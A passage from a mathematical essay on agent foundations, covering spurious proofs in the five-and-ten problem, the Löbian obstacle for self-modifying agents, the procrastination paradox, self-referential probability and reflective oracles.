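No real computer has such an oracle, and without one step 1 could search forever for a proof that doesn't exist. A bounded version works if step 1 searches through slightly longer proofs than step 2. If step 2 could find a spurious proof about an action's payoff, combining it with a proof of the real payoff would prove that the agent won't take that action, and step 1 would already have found that combined proof. But the bounded version brings back the arbitrary limit on proof length.

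Benson-Tilsen asks whether a well-chosen search order could replace step 1. He shows that for each action the agent records either the real payoff or the payoff it asked about first. To see why, note that PA proves a wrong payoff only if it proves that the agent won't take the action. It then proves every payoff for that action, so the oracle answers yes to the first question. The table shows the result for three search orders in the five-and-ten problem, if the agent takes the ten in a tie:

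| First payoff asked about for the five | First payoff asked about for the ten | Recorded for the five | Recorded for the ten | Bill taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | five |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | ten |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 10 | ten |

In the second row the agent is wrong about the five, but the mistake costs it nothing.

These orders depend on knowing the payoffs in advance. Suppose payoffs can be as high as 1000, and the agent first asks whether action *a* yields 100 and whether action *b* yields 150. If *b* yields 200, the agent never takes *a*, even if *a* yields 1000. A proof that the agent won't take *a* would make the agent record 100 for *a* and at least 150 for *b*, so it wouldn't take *a*. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

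Benson-Tilsen proves that only one kind of question order guarantees that the agent takes the best action whatever the payoffs are. For every action, the agent must first ask about the highest possible payoff, or about a formal symbol that counts as higher than every number. This amounts to playing chicken, since a proof that the agent won't take some action would make that action look as good as possible.

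He is not satisfied with this solution, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its source code would keep the rule. And the rule does not carry over easily to agents that use probabilities. Such an agent evaluates an action by conditioning on taking it, which is undefined if the action has probability 0. A rule of immediately taking any action that has probability 0 might only raise that probability to an infinitesimal.

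The guarantee also assumes that PA can prove the real payoff of each action. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which it cannot. Action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Since PA is consistent, action 1 intuitively yields 10, but PA proves that it yields 0:

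1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then PA proves that action 1 yields 10.
2. PA can check that proof, so PA also proves that the agent takes action 1.
3. PA therefore proves that the payoff is 10, and hence that PA is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, so the payoff is 0.

The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Playing chicken does not help if the agent checks action 1 first in step 1. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent would take action 1 and get 0. PA cannot rule this case out, so it cannot prove that action 1 yields 10.

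The example was a reply to a conjecture by Garrabrant that would have judged such conditionals by the length of their proofs. A commenter on Slepnev's 2011 post had similarly suggested calling a conditional spurious if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its premise. Slepnev objected that someone could defeat this test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer. The misleading conditional in the example has a short proof, and PA cannot refute its premise.

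### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that can build other agents, or rewrite itself, also has to choose its successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this choice in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A design tiles if agents with that design approve successors with the same design.

Their agent takes an action b only if it has proved b → G in its theory T, where G is the statement that the agent's goal is achieved. Suppose it considers building a successor that follows the same rule with a theory T′. The successor may be more intelligent or may face situations that its parent did not foresee, so the parent cannot predict what the successor will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff require tiling results to allow for this, and call the requirement the Vingean principle. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares see reliable reasoning about more intelligent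 successors as part of making self-improving AI safe.

The parent could try to approve the successor as follows:

1. The successor takes an action b only if T′ proves b → G.
2. If T′ proves b → G, then b → G is true.
3. So whatever action the successor takes, the goal is achieved.

The successor's source code establishes line 1. For line 2, the parent must prove in T, for every possible action b,

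□′(b → G) → (b → G),

where □′ means "provable in T′". If T′ is the same theory as T, Löb's theorem applies, and T proves this sentence only if it already proves b → G. The parent must therefore examine each possible action and prove that it achieves the goal or that the successor won't take it. An agent whose goal is to keep a reactor from overheating could approve a successor that opens one particular valve. It could not approve one that opens whichever valve it proves to be safe, unless it had checked all the valves itself.

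This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, also applies when an agent considers leaving itself unchanged, because its future self will act on proofs that the present agent has not found yet.

The parent can approve a successor with a weaker theory. For example, if T consists of PA and the assumption that everything PA proves is true, the parent can approve a successor that uses PA. That successor needs a still weaker theory for its own successor. We can rank the theories by ordinals, which continue the natural numbers past infinity, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the chain of successors must end. The first agent must also use the strongest theory in the chain.

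### Endless chains and the procrastination paradox

A chain that is not ranked in this way can go on forever. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe an infinite sequence of consistent theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … in which each theory proves that the next one is sound. The forum post *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* calls this solution Marcello's Waterfall, after Marcello Herreshoff.

But these theories are unsound, meaning that they prove statements that are false of the ordinary natural numbers. This follows from a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, which Yudkowsky reports in a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop. The theorem shows that if all the theories in an infinite sequence of this kind extend PA, they have only nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number.

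The procrastination paradox shows what can go wrong. Suppose the goal is that someone presses a button at some time, no matter when. Agent n uses the theory Tₙ. It leaves the button alone if Tₙ proves that a later agent will press it, and presses it otherwise. Tₙ can then prove the following:

1. Agent n + 1 presses the button, or Tₙ₊₁ proves that an agent after n + 1 presses it.
2. In the second case, an agent after n + 1 does press it, because Tₙ₊₁ is sound.
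3. In both cases, an agent after n presses the button.

So agent n does not press the button. No other agent presses it either, for the same reason. Line 3 is therefore false, although Tₙ proves it.

The theories remain consistent because line 3 does not specify which agent presses the button. For each particular m, Tₙ can prove that agent m does not press it. In a nonstandard model, the agent that presses the button has a number larger than every standard natural number.

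Each agent's belief that someone will press the button later depends on the next agent's reasoning, and nothing outside the chain of agents supports these beliefs. The paradox disappears if there is a last agent, because that agent could not leave the button to anyone else. It also disappears if pressing later is worth less, because each agent then does better by pressing immediately.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that, in a formal model of self-modifying agents, naive approaches produce an agent that either can put off an important task forever or cannot justify even obviously safe changes to itself. The paper argues that these problems matter beyond that model.

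Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes work with Paul Christiano that avoids both failures for some goals. Each theory proves only that the next one is consistent, which is weaker than proving it sound. The theory Tₙ consists of PA and one further axiom:

If n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

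If ZFC, the standard theory of sets, is consistent, then PA can prove for any particular n that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. But PA cannot prove the general statement that no n encodes such a proof.

Fallenstein uses this limitation to prove that the theories are consistent. If ZFC were inconsistent, there would be a least n that failed the check. Tₙ would prove no more than PA, Tₙ₋₁ would be equivalent to PA+1, and so on up to T₀, equivalent to PA+n. ZFC proves that all of these theories are consistent, so ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent". If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC would prove this, and therefore its own consistency, which is possible only if ZFC is inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. An inconsistency in any later theory would make the theory before it inconsistent, so all of them are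 consistent. Each extra axiom is therefore true, and the theories are sound.

Proving that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent is enough when the goal is that something bad never happens and a computation can check whether it happens at any given moment. If Tₙ₊₁ falsely proved that the world is never destroyed, the world would be destroyed at some moment. Tₙ₊₁ would also prove that it is destroyed at that moment, and so would be inconsistent, which Tₙ rules out. The goal of pressing a button at some time does not have this form, so an agent cannot use the chain to justify delay.

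Each theory in the chain proves less than the one before it. But from some point on, they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength, because ordinals cannot decrease forever.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also proposed parametric polymorphism, in which every agent uses the same theory. In outline, this theory has a symbol κ for an unspecified natural number, and a principle that if κ is above 0, whatever the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. An agent can use this principle to trust a successor's proofs, but only with κ − 1 in place of κ. Löb's theorem does not apply, because the theory does not prove □φ → φ for a sentence φ about κ.

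The theory is sound whatever natural number κ stands for. If κ = 0, the principle is vacuously true. If the theory is true for κ = k, everything it proves is true for k, which is the principle for κ = k + 1. A sound theory cannot prove that someone will press a button that nobody presses, so this solution avoids the procrastination paradox. However, each act of trust lowers κ by 1, so the guarantee covers only a limited number of generations, and the agent doesn't know how many.

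### Trust without proof

Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use this observation to look for tiling results about agents that maximise expected payoff. They say that one agent trusts another if the first would not prefer to modify the second, given the opportunity. The definition also covers humans who decide whether to rely on an AI system, and an AI system that lets humans shut it down.

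Their results, which they describe as mathematical sketches, concern updateless decision theory (UDT), introduced by Wei Dai. UDT recommends the action that the agent would have committed to before it learned what situation it was in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, provided the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, but a commitment to pay made before the toss is worth $45 on average. An agent that would refuse after heads therefore has a reason to change itself before the toss. A UDT agent pays without having to change itself.

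One version of the theory, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once. If payoffs depend only on the agent's outward behaviour, every policy that includes self-modification has the same expected payoff as one that behaves the same way without it. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes all the agent's actions, so the agent never has to trust a decision it cannot predict.

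UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately, so its choices can fail to coordinate. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between, and knows each time which try it is on. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it will press red on the other try with probability above 2/3, it does better to press red on this one. An agent that expects this of itself on both tries will therefore press red twice, which is like the worse of two Nash equilibria in a coordination game. Such an agent could gain by modifying itself, so a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to assume that these failures don't occur.

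The main theorem concerns a modification that forces one other choice, such as a later one. The proof compares expected payoffs:

1. Forcing the later choice is worth the same as leaving the agent unmodified and supposing that it makes that choice anyway.
2. This is worth no more than supposing that it makes the best later choice.
3. Supposing the best later choice is worth no more than supposing that the agent picks whichever later choice it then judges best.
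4. The agent already knows that it chooses in this way, so the supposition in line 3 changes nothing. Leaving itself unmodified is at least as good as forcing the choice.

The agent does not have to know what its later choice will be, so the result is consistent with the Vingean principle. But line 3 depends on the strong assumption that the agent values its unknown later choice at least as highly as if it already knew the best option. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that the assumption almost violates the principle.

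*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of research notes, considers the case where the assumption holds only approximately. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, self-modification can look better by at most ε. To remove the incentive completely, the error must shrink to zero for all possible modifications together as the agent learns.

The theorem also limits each modification to changing one choice. Demski and colleagues expect to weaken this restriction, but they think some limit will remain for agents that learn, because an agent cannot observe all the effects of a permanent change in finite time. A commenter on Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) questions whether researchers need to solve the whole problem. The commenter thinks the Löbian obstacle matters for AI that improves itself to superintelligence, but would prefer to start with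 systems whose top-level learning algorithm stays fixed. Safety properties might be easier to prove for such systems, although this approach would leave out agents that can rewrite everything about themselves.

Line 3 also requires the agent to estimate what its own later estimates will be, so its probability distribution must assign probabilities to statements about itself. Demski and colleagues do not construct such a distribution, but they suggest using a framework for self-referential probabilities that Christiano and others developed in 2013.

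## A probability assignment that describes itself

The framework suggested by Demski and colleagues grew out of an attempt to get around a theorem about truth that Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s.

### Tarski's theorem

Tarski's theorem states that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma cannot define truth for its own sentences. A truth predicate would be a formula True(y) for which the theory proves

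True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ

for every sentence φ of its language. The diagonal lemma supplies a liar sentence G for which the theory proves G ↔ ¬True(⌜G⌝). Taking φ to be G in the first formula then gives True(⌜G⌝) ↔ ¬True(⌜G⌝), so the theory is inconsistent.

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) mentions two standard responses. One uses a tower of languages, each defining truth only for the languages below it. The other accepts that some sentences, such as the liar, are neither true nor false. MIRI objects that the second approach gives the language no predicate for "undefined" and makes many harmless statements about self-reference undefined along with the liar.

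Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász propose a third response in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). Their language replaces the truth predicate with a symbol for the probability of its own sentences.

### Coherent probabilities

Giving every provable sentence probability 1, every refutable one 0, and all others 1/2 breaks the rules of probability. A reader suggested this assignment when Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, announced the result, and another reader replied with three sentences of set theory: "the axiom of choice is false", "the axiom of choice is true and the continuum hypothesis is false", and "both are true". ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, cannot settle any of the three, so each would get 1/2, for a total of 3/2. But exactly one is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1.

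Christiano and his coauthors therefore require an assignment P to be coherent. P is coherent if there is a probability distribution over models such that, for every sentence φ, P(φ) is the total probability of the models in which φ is true. A model is a mathematical structure in which every sentence of the language is either true or false.

We can also describe coherence without mentioning models. The draft lists three rules:

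- P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ).
- Every tautology has probability 1.
- Every contradiction has probability 0.

Commenters on *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* noticed that these rules don't obviously make P(φ ∧ ψ) equal to P(ψ ∧ φ). To fix this, it is enough to require that all values lie between 0 and 1 and that logically equivalent sentences have equal probabilities. The third rule is then redundant. If φ is a contradiction, φ ∧ φ and φ ∧ ¬φ are both equivalent to φ, so the first rule gives P(φ) = 2P(φ), and therefore P(φ) = 0.

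We can recover a distribution over models from such a P by building a theory at random. We go through all sentences in a fixed order and add either the sentence or its negation, using the probabilities that P gives conditional on everything added so far. The result is a complete and consistent theory, which has a model. For any sentence φ, the conditional probability of φ starts at P(φ), stays the same on average at each step, and is 0 or 1 once we have added φ or its negation. The finished theory therefore contains φ with probability P(φ).

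### The reflection principle

P(φ) is the number that the assignment gives to φ, and the expression P(⌜φ⌝) in the language is meant to stand for that number. Coherence does not guarantee that it does, because a coherent assignment could give probability 1 both to φ and to the sentence P(⌜φ⌝) = 0.

An obvious requirement would be that, for all rational numbers a and b,

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

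No coherent assignment meets this requirement. Let G be a sentence equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 1. With a = −1 and b = 1, the requirement is that P(G) < 1 if and only if the sentence P(⌜G⌝) < 1 has probability 1. That sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) would be less than 1 exactly when it equals 1.

Christiano and his coauthors keep only one direction, which they call the reflection principle:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

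A slightly weaker converse follows from the reflection principle. If the sentence a ≤ P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b has positive probability, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b. Otherwise P(φ) would lie outside the interval, say above b. By the principle, the sentence P(⌜φ⌝) > b would then have probability 1, so the sentence a ≤ P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b would have probability 0.

One reader asked whether an assignment could satisfy the principle trivially, by giving probability 1 to every sentence of the form a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b. It could not, because some of these intervals don't overlap, and a coherent assignment can't give probability 1 to two sentences that contradict each other. We do lose the ability to make exact statements about probabilities. One author compared this to programming, where he never relies on exact comparisons between floating-point numbers anyway.

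### The probabilistic liar

Now let G be the sentence "my probability is less than 1/2", so that G is equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 1/2. There are three cases:

1. If P(G) < 1/2, the principle gives probability 1 to P(⌜G⌝) < 1/2. That is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1, a contradiction.
2. If P(G) > 1/2, the principle gives probability 1 to P(⌜G⌝) > 1/2. That implies ¬G, so P(G) = 0, a contradiction.
3. If P(G) = 1/2, the principle gives probability 1 to 0.499 < P(⌜G⌝) < 0.501, and to every narrower open interval around 1/2. None of these intervals shows on which side of 1/2 the value lies, so neither G nor ¬G follows.

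The only possible value is therefore 1/2. In half of the models, by weight, G is true and P(⌜G⌝) is below 1/2, but by less than 1/n for every ordinary number n. In the other half, P(⌜G⌝) equals 1/2 or exceeds it by a similarly tiny amount. So the models contain infinitesimals, like those in Garrabrant's reading of Kakutani's theorem. For the version that uses 0.3 instead of 1/2, Yudkowsky describes the probability as having a 30% chance of being a tiny bit under 0.3 and a 70% chance of being a tiny bit over.

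The principle does not always determine a sentence's probability. Let H be a sentence equivalent to P(⌜H⌝) > 1/2. If P(H) is above 1/2, it must be 1, and if it is below 1/2, it must be 0, so the principle allows 0, 1/2 and 1. Löb's theorem implies that Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to the statement that it is provable, is in fact provable. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* began as an attempt to prove a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem that would determine the probability of sentences like H.

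### Why such an assignment exists

Let T be a consistent theory such as PA or ZFC, and add the symbol P to its language. Let K be the set of all coherent assignments for the larger language that give probability 1 to every axiom of T. Each assignment in K is an infinite list of numbers in [0, 1], one for each sentence, and a sequence of these lists converges if the numbers for each sentence converge.

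The set of all such lists is compact. K is a closed subset of it, because each equation that defines K involves only finitely many entries, so K is compact too. K is convex because a weighted average of coherent assignments is coherent. It is nonempty because T has a model, and assigning probability 1 to every sentence true in that model and 0 to every other sentence is coherent.

For each assignment P in K, let F(P) be the set of all assignments Q in K that describe P correctly. This means that whenever a < P(φ) < b, Q gives probability 1 to the sentence a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b. Such a Q may be quite wrong about its own values. But if P belongs to F(P), then P describes itself correctly, which is the reflection principle. The proof checks the conditions of Kakutani's theorem:

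- **F(P) is nonempty.** T has no axioms about the new symbol. So for any finite number of the required sentences, we can take a model of T and choose values for the symbol inside the required intervals. By the compactness theorem of logic, if every finite part of a set of sentences has a model, the whole set has one. So there is a model of T in which all the required sentences are true, and it gives a member of F(P) as above.
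- **F(P) is convex.** If two assignments both give a sentence probability 1, so does any weighted average of them.
- **F has a closed graph.** Suppose Pₙ converges to P, Qₙ belongs to F(Pₙ), and Qₙ converges to Q. If a < P(φ) < b, then a < Pₙ(φ) < b for all large n, because the interval is open. So Qₙ gives probability 1 to a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b for all large n, and therefore Q does too.

K is infinite-dimensional, so Kakutani's original theorem doesn't cover it. As a commenter pointed out, the proof needs the version by Fan and Glicksberg.

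To see what F does to the liar sentence G, we only need to track the probability of G. If P(G) is below 1/2, every Q in F(P) gives G probability 1, and if it is above 1/2, every Q gives G probability 0. If P(G) is exactly 1/2, Q can give G any probability. This is the repaired step function from the section on Kakutani's theorem, with its fixed point at 1/2.

A reader questioned the proof's claim of convexity after noticing that the assignments satisfying the reflection principle for one particular φ, a and b do not form a convex set. The assignments satisfying the whole principle need not form a convex set either. Suppose T leaves φ open, and one such assignment gives φ probability 0.2 while another gives it 0.8. Their average gives φ probability 0.5, but it also gives the sentence P(⌜φ⌝) < 0.3 probability 0.5, which violates the principle. The proof only needs each F(P) to be convex, because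 it holds P fixed while Q varies.

### What the assignment cannot do

No program can compute such an assignment. One of the authors explained in the thread that a program cannot even give values above 1/2 to all theorems of PA and values below 1/2 to all sentences that PA refutes. Suppose a program c did this, and let S be a sentence equivalent to "c outputs at most 1/2 on S". PA can check what c outputs. If the output is at most 1/2, PA proves S, so the output should have been above 1/2. If the output is above 1/2, PA refutes S, so it should have been below 1/2. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes logical inductors, which are computable and estimate their own current probabilities only approximately, with an error that shrinks over time.

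The open intervals are also essential. When a reader suggested closed ones, an author replied that the team had tried them "a fair bit, no luck so far". Closed intervals fail for the liar sentence G, whose probability would have to be 1/2. Since 1/2 lies in the closed interval from 1/2 to 1, the principle would give probability 1 to P(⌜G⌝) ≥ 1/2. That would make G false and its probability 0, which contradicts the required value of 1/2.

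P also cannot give probability 1 to the general statement that it satisfies the reflection principle. Consider again the sentence G, which is equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 1. If P(G) were below 1, the principle would give G probability 1, a contradiction, so P(G) = 1. P therefore also gives probability 1 to the false claim that P(⌜G⌝) < 1, though the error is infinitesimal. If P gave the reflection principle probability 1 as well, it would have to give probability 1 to everything the two statements together imply. But they imply that the sentence P(⌜G⌝) < 1 has probability 1, and so that the equivalent sentence G does too, which contradicts P(⌜G⌝) < 1. According to one of the authors, P gives the general reflection principle probability 0.

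*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) derives a similar contradiction from a weak set of axioms called RKf, in which everything provable has probability 1. The added axiom states that if φ has probability 1, then "φ has probability 1" also has probability 1. Let λ be equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1":

1. Suppose λ has probability 1. By the added axiom, "λ has probability 1" also has probability 1.
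2. That sentence implies ¬λ, so ¬λ has probability 1 as well, which is impossible.
3. So λ does not have probability 1, which proves λ.
4. Everything provable has probability 1, so λ has probability 1, a contradiction.

The added principle may still be true in some model of RKf. The contradiction arises when the principle becomes an axiom, because the axioms then have probability 1.

### Infinitesimals and decisions

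The infinitesimals have a drawback. Let J be a sentence equivalent to P(⌜J⌝) ≤ 0. If P(J) were positive, the principle would give probability 1 to P(⌜J⌝) > 0, which is the negation of J, so P(J) would be 0. Therefore P(J) = 0, and P gives probability 1 to P(⌜J⌝) > 0. But for every n, P also gives probability 1 to P(⌜J⌝) < 1/n. So P gives probability 1 to the claim that P(⌜J⌝) exceeds 1/n for some n, but probability 0 to the claim that it does so for any particular n. The agents in the procrastination paradox had beliefs of the same form about who would press the button.

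This violates the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability that some number has a property to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of 0, 1, …, n has it. Here the probability that some number has the property is 1, but the limit is 0.

A theory of truth based on Łukasiewicz logic, which allows truth values between 0 and 1, has a related defect. Hartry Field called it the "most successful theory so far" but gave it up because Greg Restall showed that a version with quantifiers is ω-inconsistent. This means that version can prove that some number has a property and also prove, for each number, that it lacks the property. *Infinitesimally False* argues that Field abandoned the theory too quickly.

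A reader of Yudkowsky's announcement showed that an agent using a reflective assignment can still make the mistake from the five-and-ten problem. Let G be equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 0.1, so that P(G) = 0.1. Action A yields 10 if G is false and 0 if G is true, while action B always yields 5. Since P(G) = 0.1, A should be worth 9. But suppose P gives probability 0 to the agent taking A. The agent evaluates A by dividing its probability for "G and I take A" by its probability for "I take A". Both can be infinitesimal, and the reflection principle does not constrain their ratio. If the ratio is above 1/2, the agent values A below B and takes B, which is consistent with P.

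A commenter in the thread reported similar trouble and suggested that the agent calculate each action's expected payoff without conditioning on taking that action. Agents that do this play Nash equilibria against each other. Yudkowsky also cautioned that the result does not remove the Löbian obstacle. Removing it would take a computable version of the theory and a worked example of an agent that uses it to modify itself.

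### Campbell-Moore's alternative

Philosophers reached the same paradox from a different direction. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, discusses the principle of introspection:

if the probability of φ is at least α, then "the probability of φ is at least α" has probability 1.

This is the reflection principle with a closed interval, so the liar sentence refutes it. In 2013, Michael Caie used this conflict as an initial argument against probabilism, the view that rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

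Campbell-Moore argues that banning sentences about their own probabilities, as one might do to avoid the conflict, would also exclude ordinary sentences. For example, "Annie is certain that Billy has some degree of belief strictly between 0 and 1" refers to all of Billy's beliefs at once. To express it, Campbell-Moore makes probability a predicate of sentences, and given PA, the diagonal lemma then produces the liar. Self-reference can also happen by accident. If a candidate named Smith says that he doesn't have high credence in anything the next prime minister says today, and he goes on to win, his remark was also about itself.

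Her solution extends Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth. It starts from a set of possible worlds, each with a probability distribution over worlds, and assigns truth values to sentences in stages. "The probability of φ is at least α" becomes true at a world once the worlds where φ is already true have total probability at least α. It becomes false once the worlds where φ is already false have total probability above 1 − α. Later stages only add to the truth values assigned earlier, so the process preserves order and has a least fixed point, as in Tarski's lattice theorem.

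For example, suppose a coin lands heads in one world and tails in another, and each world assigns probability 1/2 to each of the two worlds. "The coin lands heads" is settled from the start. The next stage settles "the probability of heads is at least 1/2", and the stage after that settles that this sentence has probability 1. The liar is never settled in either world, so we know only that its probability lies between 0 and 1. "The coin lands heads or the liar is true" is true in the first world and unsettled in the second, so its probability lies between 1/2 and 1.

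Campbell-Moore then restates introspection with a truth predicate, so that if it is true that the probability of φ is at least α, then "the probability of φ is at least α" has probability 1. This version is consistent. It doesn't apply to the liar, because the construction never makes "the liar's probability is at least 1/2" true.

If the distributions over worlds are countably additive, her theory also satisfies a suitable version of the Gaifman condition, which the assignment of Christiano and his coauthors badly fails. However, some laws of coherent probability no longer hold. For example, "the liar is true or it is not" does not get probability 1, because neither the liar nor its negation is settled.

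If the liar sentence has only a range of probabilities, it is unclear what odds an agent should bet at. In her thesis, *Self-referential probability* (2016), Campbell-Moore suggests that the agent shouldn't use its degrees of belief for betting then. In *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (2021), Bowen argues that a rational agent should suspend judgment about the liar, because the agent's degree of belief is itself evidence about whether the sentence is true.

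## Reflective oracles: agents that model other agents of their own kind

The assignment built by Christiano and his coauthors gives probabilities to sentences that mention those probabilities. A reflective oracle similarly answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that can consult the same oracle. As jessicata recounts in *Forum Digest* (2015), the idea grew out of Fallenstein's work on truth predicates for agents that predict each other, after Christiano suggested using Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of programs, instead of logic.

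### The regress

Suppose Ann and Bob are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's source code. They play matching pennies. If both could predict the other's move, Ann would match Bob's move and Bob would avoid Ann's, but no pair of moves satisfies both conditions. If each program runs the other to predict its move, neither finishes. The economist Ken Binmore concluded in 1987 that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while playing against them.

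A halting oracle, which determines whether any ordinary program halts, does not help. Once Ann and Bob consult it, they are no longer ordinary programs, so the oracle cannot in general answer questions about them.

Game theory avoids the regress by treating players as special. The description of a game lists the players and gives each a set of mixed strategies. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano wanted a theory that treats an opponent as an ordinary part of the environment, like a rock or a cloud.

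### What the oracle must answer

Their programs can toss coins and consult an oracle. A question to the oracle consists of a program M and a rational number p between 0 and 1, and the answer is 0 or 1, possibly chosen at random. Every consultation uses fresh randomness, so the probability O(M, p) of the answer 1 describes the oracle's behaviour completely. The oracle is reflective if, for every M and p:

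- O(M, p) = 1 whenever M outputs 1 with probability above p.
- O(M, p) = 0 whenever M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p.

In every other case O(M, p) can be any number from 0 to 1. If M is certain to output 0 or 1, the only such case is when p equals the probability that M outputs 1. If M can run forever, there are more such cases. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never halts. The oracle must answer 1 when p is below 0.3 and 0 when p is above 0.5, but O(M, p) can take any value when p is from 0.3 to 0.5.

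The oracles that Fallenstein and colleagues construct behave more regularly. Each program has a single number q in the open range, which we can call its completed probability, and the oracle answers 1 for every p below q and 0 for every p above it. If q is 0.4 in the example, the oracle answers as if M always halts and outputs 1 with probability 0.4.

A program can find q to any accuracy by repeated halving. It first queries the oracle at p = 1/2, then at 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. If one of these thresholds equals q, the answer may be random, but the search converges to q either way. However, no program can in general determine q exactly. This oracle therefore cannot be used to write the earlier program that had no fixed point, which reads its own probability exactly and outputs 1 only if that probability is below 1/2.

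### A program that contradicts the oracle

Let T be a program that queries the oracle on (T, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the answer. Kleene's recursion theorem lets T refer to its own source code. Let r = O(T, 1/2) be the probability that the oracle returns 1. Then T outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

The argument for the probabilistic liar applies again. If r were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 with certainty, and if r were above 1/2, it would have to answer 0 with certainty, so both cases are contradictory. If r is 1/2, T outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the definition then permits any r. So every reflective oracle answers 1 to this question with probability exactly 1/2. If T used the threshold 1/3 instead, the same argument would give r = 2/3.

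A program that repeats the oracle's answer does not determine r, since there are reflective oracles with r equal to 0, 1/2 and 1. Similarly, the sentence stating that its own probability is above 1/2 does not determine that probability.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

The proof applies the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to the set of pairs of infinite lists of numbers in [0, 1]. The first list in a pair contains, for every question (M, p), a proposed probability query(M, p) that the oracle answers 1. The second contains, for every program M, a proposed probability eval(M) that M outputs 1. A program here includes the contents of its memory, so running M for one step gives another program N.

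The set-valued map F sends a pair (query, eval) to all pairs (query′, eval′) that satisfy these conditions:

- query′(M, p) is 1 if eval(M) > p, and 0 if eval(M) < p.
- If M has halted with output 0 or 1, eval′(M) is that output.
- If the first step of M leads to N without a coin toss or a question, eval′(M) = eval(N).
- If M first tosses a coin, eval′(M) is the average of eval over the two resulting programs, weighted by the coin's probabilities.
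- If M first asks the oracle about (L, p), eval′(M) is the same kind of average, with weights query(L, p) and 1 − query(L, p).

The set of all pairs is compact and convex. Each value of F is nonempty and convex because the conditions either fix an entry or leave it free. F also has a closed graph because, as with the map in the proof for self-describing probabilities, the equations and the requirements that depend on strict inequalities still hold in the limit. A commenter on Fallenstein's *Multibit reflective oracles* (2015) noted that checking sequences is enough to show that a graph is closed only in suitable spaces. It is enough here because there are countably many questions and programs.

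At a fixed point, every program's eval is consistent with the program's next step, and the oracle's answers are consistent with eval. By induction on n, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within n steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that M outputs 0 within n steps. As n grows, these bounds converge to the two ends of the open range, so the oracle is reflective and eval(M) is the completed probability. For a program that loops forever, the conditions only require its value to equal the value of its next state, which any constant satisfies.

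For some finite sets of questions, Nash's theorem is enough to show that suitable answers exist. Suppose there are n questions, and each program in them consults the oracle at most B times, only on questions in the set. Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with n(2B + 1) players whose equilibria give suitable answers. One player per question supplies the answer's probability. Other players copy that probability to simulate repeated consultations, and the rest keep the copies accurate by playing a variant of matching pennies against the copying players. Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can therefore find the oracle's answers for such a set.

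### Agents that maximise expected utility

An agent can choose between two actions, 0 and 1, with a single question. Let W(a) be a program that simulates the environment when the agent takes action a, and let u be a utility between 0 and 1. Define a program E that outputs 1 with probability

(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1)/2.

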